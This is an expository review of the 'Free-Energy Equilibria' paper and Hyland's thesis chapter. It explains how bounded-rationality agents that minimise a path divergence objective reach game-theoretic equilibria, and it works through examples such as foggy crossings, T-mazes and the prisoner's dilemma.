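# Free-Energy Equilibria: Conor Heins, Jan Kulveit and Co-authors on Interactions Between Boundedly Rational Agents

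## The paper, its authors and the problem it addresses

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) introduced the free-energy equilibrium, a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a free-energy equilibrium, each player follows a rule of behaviour, and no player can lower their free energy by changing only their own rule. Free energy here is roughly the distance between the future a player expects and the future that player would like. The paper appeared at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop on models of human feedback for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Anyone who trains a system on people's feedback needs some account of how people choose, including how they choose badly.

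The abstract of *Free-Energy Equilibria* starts from agents that minimise free energy in an environment they can only partly see. The authors put several such agents together, define their equilibrium, and relate it to equilibria that game theorists already use. To study cooperation, they compare what the agents reach separately with joint free-energy minimisation, in which all the policies are chosen together to minimise a free energy of the group. Here they extend ideas from mechanism design, the branch of economics about writing rules under which self-interested people produce good outcomes. Because the agents may differ in how rational they are and may have wrong beliefs about the world, the authors expect the framework to help with human-AI interaction. The paper is early theoretical work whose subtitle begins with "Toward", and the abstract mentions no experiment.

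### The authors and the three texts

The eight authors come, roughly, from game theory, alignment research and active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways an agent with a model of its world minimises free energy. David Hyland, the first author, was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, supervised by two of the co-authors, Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez. Vojtěch Kovařík also works on game theory, and the Czech Technical University's *Publications 2023* includes an article by Kovařík and others on solving games in which players lack full information.

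Jan Kulveit, the last author, trained as a physicist and co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he studies systems composed of humans and AIs. Tomáš Gavenčiak, the second author, belongs to the research team Kulveit coordinates at Charles University.

Lancelot Da Costa and Conor Heins bring the expertise in active inference. Both worked at the research lab of VERSES, an AI company. Heins is fourth of the eight authors. In June 2024 the podcast Active Inference Insights introduced him, in the episode *Collective Behaviour, Attention, Intelligence*, as a senior machine-learning research engineer at VERSES and a PhD student at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior; he had defended his doctoral thesis in Konstanz that April. He studied group behaviour. In *Collective behavior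 from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2024) modelled each fish in a school or bird in a flock as an agent that acts to avoid surprising sensations, and found that the group held together and moved in a common direction although the model had no explicit rules for either. That background seems a natural fit for a paper about several free-energy-minimising agents. Heins appears to have made no separate public statement about the equilibrium paper, and there is no public breakdown of who contributed what.

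Later in 2024, Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues presented a companion paper, *Path Divergence Objective*, at a NeurIPS workshop on neuroscience and AI. It concerns a single agent and is named after the quantity the agent minimises, which weighs the agent's preferences against the cost of processing information. The other authors are Da Costa, Wooldridge and Kulveit.

Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (April 2026), contains the fullest version of the theory. Chapter 7 grew out of the companion paper, and chapter 10 grew out of the equilibrium paper, for which Hyland marks Gavenčiak as an equal contributor. The 2024 abstract contains no definitions or proofs, but chapter 10 does.

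Hyland's thesis chapter differs from the workshop paper. The 2024 abstract refers only to "a free-energy functional", whereas the thesis names the quantity that agents minimise as the path divergence objective. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, summarise the workshop paper as an extension of expected free energy to joint policies. Expected free energy, the standard objective for choosing actions in active inference, has a different formula from the path divergence objective, so the quantity may have changed between the two versions. Joint free-energy minimisation is prominent in the abstract but has no section of its own in the thesis chapter, which covers the design of incentives instead. A theorem in the thesis may therefore be newer than the workshop paper, and Heins's co-authorship of that paper is not enough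 reason to credit him with it. Hyland thanks him and other collaborators in the acknowledgements.

### Players who choose perfectly

One example illustrates most of the game theory that the paper builds on. Two drivers reach a narrow crossing in fog at the same moment. Each has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. For example, a driver's policy might be to stop nine times in ten after seeing headlights and otherwise drive on. Each driver also has a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for that driver. In this example, going first has a utility of 2, letting the other go first 1, both waiting 0, and a collision −10. In Hyland's version, utility depends on the whole history of the game, so a driver can care about how the crossing went as well as who got across.

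In a simpler version without fog, each driver chooses once, to go or to wait. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. "You go, I wait" is one. If you switched to waiting, your payoff would drop from 2 to 0, and if I switched to going, mine would drop from 1 to −10. "I go, you wait" is another, and the definition doesn't specify which of the two the drivers should play.

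Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, each way round half the time, and both obey. Each driver then averages 1.5. A driver who ignored the light and always went would average −4, and one who always waited would average 0.5. The light therefore gives a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a jointly randomised plan that no player gains by abandoning before the plan is drawn. It is called "coarse" because each driver must decide whether to follow the light before seeing its colour. Stricter versions of the concept also require that nobody wants to disobey after seeing it. Hyland cares about such plans because real groups do have outside devices that coordinate them, and because players who learn by repeated play may never settle on one policy each. In that case, a joint distribution describes what they have been doing better than a pair of separate policies would.

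Both definitions assume that the drivers calculate without error or effort and know what the other will do, or at least the probability of each action. Drivers in fog are not in this position. *Bounded rationality* is the general term for making decisions with limited information, time or capacity to think. For example, a chess player with a minute left on the clock plays a familiar move instead of searching for the best one. Pedro Ortega, Naftali Tishby (2015) and colleagues proposed treating such choices as minimising a free energy, using mathematics from physics and information theory. Hyland credits Ortega with laying the foundation for the second half of the thesis.

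Hyland distinguishes several ways a bounded player falls short. The player has to estimate the hidden state of the game from partial observations, and can usually do so only approximately. Even with a good estimate, the player may settle for a merely decent policy. Players also differ in how far they revise their view of the past after later evidence, and in whether they foresee further revisions. The results in the thesis chapter mainly concern the choice of policy.

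### Agents with a model of the world

Active inference began in neuroscience, in the work of Karl Friston and others in the mid-2000s. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an AI safety podcast interview, Kulveit called the field "very ambitious" and said its followers claim, roughly, that it is "a super general theory of agency in living systems". The equilibrium paper doesn't depend on so strong a claim and only needs a way to write beliefs and preferences in the same mathematical language. Two pieces of that language matter most.

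The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions Q and P it is the average, with outcomes weighted by Q, of the logarithm of Q/P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a commuter expects to arrive on time with probability 0.5, but has preferences that, written as a probability distribution, put 0.9 on arriving on time. The divergence is then 0.51, using natural logarithms. Taking an earlier bus that raises the probability of arriving on time to 0.8 reduces the divergence to 0.04. Certainty of being on time would give 0.11, which is worse than the result at 0.8, because the divergence grows as the probability moves away from 0.9 in either direction. An agent that minimises a divergence therefore need not behave like one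 that wants as much of a good thing as possible.

The other piece is *variational free energy*, which belongs to perception. An agent receives an observation o and wants to know its hidden cause s. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, P(s | o), but to apply it the agent must work out how probable the observation was overall, by adding up every possible way in which it could have come about. In a world of any complexity there are far too many. So the agent picks an approximate belief Q from some manageable family and adjusts it to make the following quantity small:

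F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o)

The last part, −log P(o), is the *surprise*, which is large when the observation is improbable under the agent's model. Since the KL divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise, which is why free energy is called an upper bound on surprise. The agent can compute F without knowing P(s | o), because the two terms can be rearranged as the average under Q of log Q(s) − log P(s, o), which contains only the agent's current belief and its model.

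Suppose someone looks out at a wet lawn. Before looking, she gave rain a probability of 0.3, and she thinks the lawn would be wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. The overall probability of a wet lawn is then 0.41, and the surprise is 0.89. If she keeps her belief in rain at 0.3 after seeing the lawn, her free energy is 1.16. It falls as she moves her belief towards the correct value of 0.66, where it reaches its minimum of 0.89, so minimising free energy leads her to the right conclusion.

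An agent can change its beliefs to fit its observations, as it does in perception, or act so that its observations fit its model. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, describe the addition of action as the step that turned older theories of the brain as an inference machine into active inference. In their account, the agent has no separate reward function. Its model describes how things should go from its own point of view, and the agent acts to make the model come true. Hyland departs from this slightly by splitting the model into a world model, which holds the agent's probabilities for how states, observations and actions will unfold, and a preference model, which gives more weight to the histories the agent likes better. The split makes it easier to describe an agent that knows things are going badly.

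### The gap between the two fields

Hyland complains in chapter 10 that game theory and active inference each have what the other lacks. Game theorists usually assume perfect rationality and don't explicitly describe what players believe or how they revise their beliefs. Active inference researchers describe beliefs in detail, but they have modelled communication, competition, coordination and collective movement among several agents only case by case. They have a common formalism for a single agent, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see, but no general theory of that kind for several agents.

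The charge against game theory is somewhat too strong. Since John Harsanyi's work in the late 1960s, game theorists have had models in which players hold explicit beliefs about things they cannot observe, including one another's aims. Economists have also studied bounded rationality at length, and Hyland cites much of this literature, including work on rational inattention, where people choose what to pay attention to, and quantal response equilibrium, where players choose better actions more often, but not always. Hyland makes the narrower point that the bounded-rationality models of strategic interaction do not represent the internal model an agent uses to plan. That seems right to me for quantal response equilibrium, at least, which specifies how often players err but not what they believe about the world.

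 Players with wrong or crude pictures of their surroundings are the ones the authors most want to include.

The criticism of active inference holds up better. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré identified the same gap in the same year but approached it from the other side, by having active-inference agents play repeated strategic games. They found that the expected free energy of the whole group is not necessarily minimised, even though every member is minimising its own. A theory of one agent therefore cannot simply be scaled up to a group, and some notion of equilibrium is needed to connect the two.

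Hyland wants such a theory to cover agents that persist through time, interact with the world through a limited interface, have different beliefs and preferences, act under uncertainty in surroundings they only partly observe, and are rational to different degrees. The setting is the partially observable stochastic game, which is played over several steps and in which each player sees only part of a changing state. The two drivers in the fog would be playing one if they could creep forward. For the equilibrium results, Hyland makes more conventional assumptions than this list suggests. Every player knows the structure of the game and the other players' utilities and policies, and holds beliefs about the world fixed while policies change.

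## What each agent minimises

Each player in Hyland's version of the theory minimises the path divergence objective, which comes from the 2024 companion paper. Hyland derives it in chapter 7 of the thesis for an agent that acts over a fixed number of steps. The derivation starts from an ordinary utility maximiser that is penalised for thinking.

### Utility minus the cost of leaving a habit

The agent begins with a *prior policy*, written π₀, which is its habitual way of acting, and with a model of how the world responds. Together these give a probability Q₀(h) to every possible history h of states, observations and actions. By thinking, the agent can move to a different set of expectations, Q, which includes a new policy π. Hyland assumes that the effort of thinking reduces utility in direct proportion, and that the KL divergence of Q from Q₀ measures the effort. The agent then behaves as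 if it chose Q to maximise

E_Q[U(h)] − (1/β) KL(Q ‖ Q₀)

The first term is the utility the agent expects under Q. The *rationality parameter* β is a positive number that sets the weight of utility relative to effort.

Suppose a commuter takes the usual route nine mornings in ten and a shortcut on the tenth, and the shortcut is better by one unit of utility. The best policy under this formula multiplies each habitual probability by exp(βU) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 1 the commuter takes the shortcut on 23% of mornings, at β = 2 on 45%, and at β = 4 on 86%. As β approaches 0, the penalty for departing from habit outweighs any gain in utility, and the commuter keeps to the original nine-to-one split. As β grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the commuter always takes the shortcut, as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would.

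Gavenčiak and colleagues describe this range as "highly irrational to perfectly rational". The lower end is irrational only if the habit is bad, since a commuter with excellent habits does very well at β = 0. The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of utility, because doubling every utility has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β.

The KL divergence is a somewhat odd measure of effort, because it depends on what the agent ends up doing and not on how much work the decision took. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then plays the habitual move counts as having made no effort. The abstract of the companion paper presents the objective as derived from physical principles. In the thesis, Hyland refers to an axiomatic argument for the KL penalty and adds, as a heuristic, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body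 temperature that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far too little to explain why people find it tiring to change a plan. The KL penalty is better understood as a modelling assumption.

### Preferences written as probabilities

To connect this agent with active inference, Hyland turns its utilities into a probability distribution, the *preference model*:

P̃(h) = exp(βU(h)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(βU) over all histories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If there are only two histories, with utilities 1 and 0, the better one has probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 4.

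The rest is algebra. Solving the definition for utility gives U = (1/β)(log P̃ + log Z). Put that into the original formula and multiply by β, which changes no choices because β is positive. Then drop log Z, which is the same whatever the agent does, and reverse the sign, so that the agent now minimises

E_Q[log Q(h) − log P̃(h) − log Q₀(h)]

The first two terms together are a KL divergence. This gives the path divergence objective:

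G = KL(Q ‖ P̃) − E_Q[log Q₀(h)]

The divergence is the gap between the expected and the preferred future. The other term is a cross-entropy, the average surprise of the agent's new expectations measured against its old ones. It is large when the agent plans actions that its habits made improbable. Hyland assumes that Q₀ gives every history nonzero probability, since otherwise a single unprecedented action would make the cross-entropy infinite.

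The agent itself has not changed at any point in this derivation. Whatever policy maximises utility minus effort also minimises G.

### Wishful thinking

Q contains both a policy and beliefs about the world, and so far nothing stops the agent from choosing its beliefs as well. If it can choose freely, the optimum is

Q*(h) ∝ Q₀(h) exp(βU(h))

This is the prior model with extra weight on whatever the agent likes. Suppose someone has a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning, where winning is worth 5 units of utility and losing is worth 0. Under the formula with β = 1, this person believes the chance of winning is 60%. This wishful thinking arises because expecting a better future raises expected utility just as effectively as bringing one about.

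Hyland rules this out for the rest of the chapter by holding the world model fixed and letting only the policy vary. Q and Q₀ then contain the same probabilities for how states follow actions and how observations follow states. These cancel in the ratio Q/Q₀, which leaves

KL(Q ‖ Q₀) = E_Q[Σₜ log (π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ) / π₀(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ))]

The penalty now applies only to departures from the agent's habitual actions, averaged over the situations the agent expects to be in. The ticket holder still believes the chance is 1% and decides only whether to buy tickets.

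Under further conditions on memory and preferences, Hyland gives an algorithm that finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. At each point, it weights the habitual actions by their consequences, including the effort of later departures from habit. The algorithm has to visit every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with little time could hardly run it, so the objective describes a bounded agent's behaviour rather than its reasoning.

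Hyland returns to chosen beliefs as the subject of chapter 8, where the agent weighs how pleasant, useful or accurate a belief is against a KL penalty for changing its mind. Hyland uses simulations of this trade-off to imitate confirmation bias.

### The debt to Ortega and Braun

Much of this mathematics is older. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, maximised the same quantity, expected utility minus a KL penalty, and obtained the same reweighted distribution. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), a longer statement of the theory, explains that computing the exact best policy is often infeasible, especially when the agent sees only part of the state. The theory therefore includes the agent's limits in its goal instead of treating them as a failure to be perfectly rational.

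Ortega and Braun also had a remedy for wishful thinking. They drew a decision problem as a tree and allowed a different rationality parameter at each branching point. The parameter is positive where the agent chooses and zero where chance decides, which leaves the chance probabilities unchanged. A parameter of minus infinity represents a perfect opponent, who always picks what is worst for the agent. Hyland holds the world model fixed, which amounts to setting the parameter to zero wherever chance decides.

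They also proposed reading the parameter β as the number of options an agent samples before taking the best one. This would tie β to something countable, but their theorem only weakly supports it. The theorem bounds the difference between the two ways of choosing by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. Both ways settle on the best option when that number is large, so they would have to agree there anyway. When the number is small and the agent is most limited, the bound can be too loose to be useful.

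Hyland and co-authors add the hidden state, policies that depend on the agent's observations, and the link to active inference. Kuhn (2025) made a similar link in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, starting from Ortega and Braun's bounded agent. Kuhn found that this agent behaves like an active inference agent when the state of the world is visible, but values information slightly differently when the state is hidden.

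### Is curiosity explained?

Gavenčiak and colleagues list curiosity-driven exploration among the behaviours their objective can model. In the thesis the case for this rests on a theorem that splits the divergence into three parts, where s, o and a stand for whole sequences of states, observations and actions:

KL(Q ‖ P̃) = − E_Q[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))] + E_Q[KL(Q(o | s, a) ‖ P̃(o | a))] + KL(Q(a) ‖ P̃(a))

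Hyland calls the quantity after the minus sign the *epistemic value*. It measures how much the agent learns about the hidden states from its observations, and because it is subtracted, learning more makes the divergence smaller. The middle part, the *pragmatic value*, is smaller when the agent expects to observe what it prefers to observe. The last part, the *intention-behaviour gap*, is the distance between what the agent expects to do and what it would prefer to do. A person who would prefer to exercise but expects to stay on the sofa has a large gap. Hyland suggests that people may tolerate such a gap when the information or the outcomes make up for it.

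The theorem assumes that, once the observations and actions are known, the preference model assigns the same probabilities to the hidden states as the world model does. Hyland interprets this as saying that the agent has preferences only about what it observes and does, but such preferences don't generally satisfy the assumption. If utility ignores the hidden states, the preference model P̃, as Hyland defines it, gives them all equal probability, whereas the world model usually gives some a much higher probability than others. To satisfy the assumption in general, the utility function must reward histories in which the agent can tell what the hidden state was. The agent then values finding things out, but only because the modeller built that preference into the utility function.

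A more basic problem is that the theorem splits only the first term of the objective. Minimising that term favours varied, informative futures because the term contains the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out the agent's expectations are, with a minus sign. The cross-entropy contains the same entropy with a plus sign, so the two cancel. This leaves only utility and the penalty for leaving the habit, which the derivation started from.

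If an agent has no preferences, so that every history has the same utility, minimising the path divergence objective makes it follow its habits, however much there is to learn. An agent that minimises expected free energy will instead explore even when no outcome is rewarding, according to *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019).

The path divergence agent seeks information that will help it choose better later, as ordinary expected-utility maximisers do. Economists call the benefit the value of information. Beren Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), makes the same point about reward maximisation, and adds that the value of information is usually intractable to compute exactly. Millidge traces exploration for its own sake to objectives that minimise a divergence. Hyland's objective contains such a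 divergence, but the cross-entropy cancels the extra exploration. Other attempts to derive curiosity from first principles have also run into trouble. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) proves that epistemic value does not follow directly from the kind of free energy used in perception.

For ordinary utilities, the decomposition renames a kind of curiosity that decision theory already described. The model also explains how habit and limited effort weaken this curiosity, since an agent that will use information poorly has less reason to collect it.

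### The T-maze

Hyland tests the objective in simulation on a T-maze, a small standard problem about gathering information. A reward of +1 lies in the left or right arm, with equal probability, and a punishment of −4 lies in the other. A third arm holds a cue that shows which arm has the reward. The agent makes two moves, and Hyland varies the penalty for visiting the cue.

Guessing yields −1.5 on average, while visiting the cue and then collecting the reward yields 1 minus the cost of the cue. The best policy is therefore to visit the cue when it costs less than 1 and otherwise to do nothing, which is what the expected-utility maximiser in the simulation does. Some proponents of active inference have used T-mazes to argue that such an agent has no interest in the cue. Kuhn replies that it has good reason to visit it. In a version with payoffs of +1 and −1, where the agent cannot leave an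 arm after entering it, guessing is worth 0 on average and looking at the cue first is worth 1.

The two agents that minimise expected free energy make different mistakes. The standard one stops visiting the cue once the cost exceeds the information gain. Learning which of two equally likely arms holds the reward gives an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69, so this agent should stop when visiting is still better than doing nothing. The "sophisticated" agent, which plans how it will react to what it learns, keeps visiting the cue at costs between 1 and 1.5, where doing nothing would be better. This is apparently because it counts the information twice, once for the reward it brings and once for its own sake. Above 1.5 it enters an arm at random, sees what is there and goes to the correct arm on its second move, for an average of −0.5. That is worse than staying put, but if the agent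 adds 0.69 for information, the plan scores 0.19 and ranks higher.

Hyland ran the path divergence agent with a habit of moving at random and β at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The agent has no sharp threshold of this kind, and its average reward rises smoothly towards the optimum as β grows. Suppose seeing the cue reduces the reward by 0.5, the agent's habit makes four destinations equally likely on each move, and payoffs are received on every visit. The optimum is then 0.5, and a hand calculation gives the agent an average of about −0.41 at β = 1, 0.38 at β = 4, and almost exactly 0.5 at β = 16. At β = 1 it often enters an arm without seeing the cue, and sometimes ignores the cue after seeing it.

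The smoothness comes partly from the set-up. In Hyland's comparison, the expected free energy agents always take the action with the lowest score. Active inference modellers often let an agent choose among plans at random, with better plans more likely, which would blur the thresholds too. The simulation uses no human or animal data, so it shows how the models differ but not which of them describes real human or animal behaviour.

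In the maze, Hyland's formula gives a higher epistemic value to an agent that ignores what the cue shows than to one that follows it. If an agent always visits the cue and then goes where it points, anyone who knew its moves could work out where the reward was, so the observations add nothing and the epistemic value is zero. An agent that visits the cue and then picks an arm at random gets the full 0.69. The other terms compensate for this, but it is hard to call this quantity the agent's curiosity.

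### Does the free-energy language help?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, has argued that it generally does not. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a blog post from early 2023, he objects to Karl Friston's principle as a theory of the whole brain. Byrnes calls the principle a tautology because it holds for anything that keeps itself intact, including bacteria, and he argues that anything derived from it also follows from the underlying premises without it. He asks what happens if a thermostat's spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater runs. He argues that people can answer easily if they think of a thermostat as a feedback system, but would struggle if they think of it as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true.

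Roman Leventov replied that March, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, that the principle is valuable because it is general. Nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have, and a framework that covers many kinds of agent lets alignment researchers discuss goals without first knowing the design. But Leventov conceded that active inference is inspired by the principle and does not follow from it.

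This concession matters for Hyland's objective, which doesn't follow from the principle either, but from an assumption about how much effort thinking takes. That assumption might be false, so the charge of tautology doesn't apply to the objective. A modeller can still fit any behaviour by declaring it the agent's habit and making all utilities equal. To test the objective, someone would have to measure the habit separately and then change the stakes. In the commuter's case, each extra unit of advantage should multiply the odds of taking the shortcut by the same factor, exp(β), and an experiment could find that it doesn't.

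In a later addition to the post, Byrnes objects that people can want things without expecting them, and expect things without wanting them, which seems incompatible with a theory that treats goals as predictions. Hyland largely avoids this problem by giving the agent separate world and preference models. In the comments under *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes argues that preventing wishful thinking requires keeping beliefs and desires separate and updating them differently. The lottery ticket example supports this, because the agent fools itself when the same objective governs both its beliefs and its actions. Hyland's remedy is to exempt the beliefs from that objective.

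Under *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a commenter asks why a goal should be a probability distribution when a utility function would do, and suspects that the change only rearranges terms. Leventov answers that real goals are almost never sharp. But a utility function can also rank outcomes by degree, and for this objective Hyland's derivation shows that the commenter is right, since both forms lead to the same policies. The form with utility and effort is easier to understand and calculate with, while the form with a probability distribution makes it easier to compare the agent with those in active inference.

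Leventov criticises active inference on the grounds that real agents cannot fit all their beliefs into one coherent probability distribution. This applies to Hyland's model more directly than most of Byrnes's criticisms do. Hyland's agent is limited in how far it will depart from its habits, but it holds a single distribution over every possible history and, in this chapter, updates it perfectly.

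## The equilibrium and how it differs from older ones

When several agents minimise the path divergence objective in the same world, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies in which each policy is a best response to the others. Hyland gives the definitions and theorems in chapter 10 of the thesis.

### The game and the two definitions

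In a partially observable stochastic game, chance picks the first state. For the two drivers in the fog, the state might be the position and speed of both cars. Each player receives a private observation, such as a glimpse of headlights, whose probability depends on the state. All players then act simultaneously. The state and their actions determine how likely each next state is. The players then receive new observations and act again, for T rounds in all. Each player's utility can depend on the whole history. Hyland assumes that players never forget what they have seen or done, which game theorists call perfect recall.

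Each player i has their own rationality parameter βᵢ and their own habit πᵢ⁰. With beliefs about the world held fixed, the path divergence objective amounts, up to a constant, to

Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = −βᵢ E[Uᵢ(h)] + KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ⁰)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and the KL term adds up player i's expected departures from habit over all the steps. A set of independent policies is an *independent free-energy equilibrium* if

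Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Gᵢ(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative policy π̂ᵢ. This is Nash's condition with free energy in place of utility.

The *coarse correlated free-energy equilibrium* applies the same test to a jointly randomised plan. No player can lower their free energy by abandoning the plan before the actions are drawn. Suppose the drivers at the crossing have a traffic light, and each is in the habit of going half the time. Obeying the light earns 1.5 on average, but it departs from habit by log 2, or 0.69, because each driver must take a definite action instead of tossing a coin. With the payoffs used earlier, obeying is better than ignoring the light only if β is above about 0.27. The light is therefore always an equilibrium for perfectly rational drivers, but not for drivers with a very low β, for whom obeying takes more effort than the payoff justifies. Every independent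 free-energy equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one, since a set of separate policies is a special case of a joint plan.

Hyland's term "equilibrium" describes the agents' policies. The word can mislead readers who come from active inference, where researchers describe living things as systems far from physical equilibrium with their surroundings. A body at 37 °C in a cold room, for example, reaches physical equilibrium only after death. The drivers are in equilibrium in Hyland's sense when neither has a reason to change the rule they follow, even if they are still moving, burning fuel and learning where the other car is.

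Besides common knowledge of the game and fixed beliefs about the world, the theorems require finite sets of states, actions and observations and a finite number of steps. Every habit must also have full support, meaning it gives each action a nonzero probability. The assumption of common knowledge limits the results considerably. The abstract of *Free-Energy Equilibria* highlights agents with "biased or incorrect world models", and the definitions allow them, but the theorems compare the new equilibria with the old ones only when every agent is right about the game.

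### As the players become more rational

Hyland's main theorem concerns a sequence of coarse correlated free-energy equilibria in which every player's β grows without limit. Any plan that the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to (an accumulation point) is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium, and is a Nash equilibrium if the policies are independent.

The proof rearranges the definition. If no player can lower their free energy by deviating, then the utility a player could gain by deviating is limited:

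gain in utility ≤ (KL of the deviation − KL of the current policy) / β

Full support keeps the numerator bounded as β grows. If a player's habit gives every action at least probability m, the KL divergence of any policy from that habit over T steps is at most T log(1/m). The player can therefore gain at most T log(1/m)/β by deviating, which vanishes as β grows. For a single choice with m = 0.1 and β = 100, this limit is about 0.023. The numerator can depend on β, contrary to what Hyland states in the proof, because the equilibrium policies change with β. The bound holds for every β, however, so the conclusion stands.

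Some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any sequence of this kind, so the converse of the theorem is false. Suppose two people each have a button, and each receives 1 if both press and nothing otherwise. Neither person pressing is a Nash equilibrium, because pressing alone gains nothing. But if each person's habit is to press even 1% of the time, there is a small chance that the other will press, so pressing is slightly better than not pressing. At low β, this advantage has little effect on behavior. Once β passes about 37, the only free-energy equilibrium has both people pressing almost always.

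In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) similarly found that their equilibrium approaches only a subset of the Nash equilibria as players' errors vanish. They also showed that it selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games. In Hyland's version, habits influence which equilibrium it selects. At β = 0 the players follow their habits, and one can trace the equilibrium from there as β rises. If one driver habitually goes six times in ten and the other four times in ten, the path leads to the equilibrium in which the first driver goes and the second waits.

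### One choice each

In a one-shot game, each player chooses a single action at the same time as the others. Let u(a) be the utility a player expects from action a, given the others' policies. The player minimises

Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π⁰(a)] − β Σ π(a) u(a)

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must change nothing. This requires log[π(a)/π⁰(a)] − βu(a) to be the same for every action, so

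π(a) ∝ π⁰(a) exp(β u(a))

The commuter choosing between two routes followed the same formula. In a game, though, u(a) depends on the other players' probabilities, which in turn depend on this player's, so the equations for all players have to hold at the same time.

If the habit is uniform, the factor π⁰(a) drops out, leaving the standard "logit" form of McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, in which players err at random and expect the others to do the same. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, attribute the randomness to bounded rationality or to influences the researcher cannot observe. In Hyland's model it comes from the effort of leaving a habit, but the choice probabilities are the same. Hyland therefore calls the one-shot free-energy equilibrium a "prior-weighted" quantal response equilibrium.

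### Cooperating out of habit

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the weighting can matter. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Whatever the other does, defecting pays more, by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the average advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + p. When both players have the same habit p⁰ and the same β, the equilibrium satisfies

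p / (1 − p) = [p⁰ / (1 − p⁰)] exp(−β(1 + p))

This has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. The table also includes players who care about each other, whose utility is the sum of both payoffs.

| Habit of cooperating | β | Utility | Cooperation in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | own payoff | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | own payoff | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 5 | own payoff | 0.05 |
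| 0.5 | 1 | both payoffs | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 5 | both payoffs | 0.99 |

The cooperation rate of 0.64 comes entirely from habit. A habit of cooperating with probability 0.9 works like a bonus of log(9)/β for cooperating. At β = 1 the bonus is 2.2, which exceeds the advantage of defecting, but at β = 5 it is only 0.44, and cooperation collapses. By contrast, players who care about each other cooperate more as β rises, because they get better at pursuing something they want.

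The habitual cooperators also do not reciprocate, which makes them easy to exploit. Suppose one player has a habit of cooperating with probability 0.9, the other has a uniform habit, and both have β = 1. The first then cooperates with probability 0.74 and the second with probability 0.15. The first player cooperates more than against a fellow cooperator, because defecting gains less against someone who usually defects. On average, the first player earns 0.75 and the second earns 3.70.

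### What is new?

Goeree and colleagues note that an ordinary quantal response equilibrium can explain any cooperation rate below one half in a prisoner's dilemma. The habit removes that limit, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had already objected that McKelvey and Palfrey's concept, in its general form, can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. Goeree and colleagues reply that it makes testable predictions if the random disturbances to each action's payoff are independent and identically distributed, as researchers normally assume. A habit breaks that assumption because it favours some actions before payoffs are considered. Whatever the payoffs and β, a modeller can reproduce any behaviour π that gives every action some probability by setting the habit proportional to π(a) exp(−βu(a)).

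Goeree and colleagues discuss an experiment that illustrates the problem. People played a prisoner's dilemma against changing partners, with payoffs of 10, 8, 3.5 and 0, and cooperated 20 to 25% of the time in the later rounds. A uniform habit with β = 0.4 predicts 22% cooperation, and so does a habit that puts probability 0.9 on cooperating, with β = 1.09. Both fit the data, but a second experiment with every payoff halved could distinguish them. With each β unchanged, the uniform habit would predict 36% cooperation and the 0.9 habit 70%.

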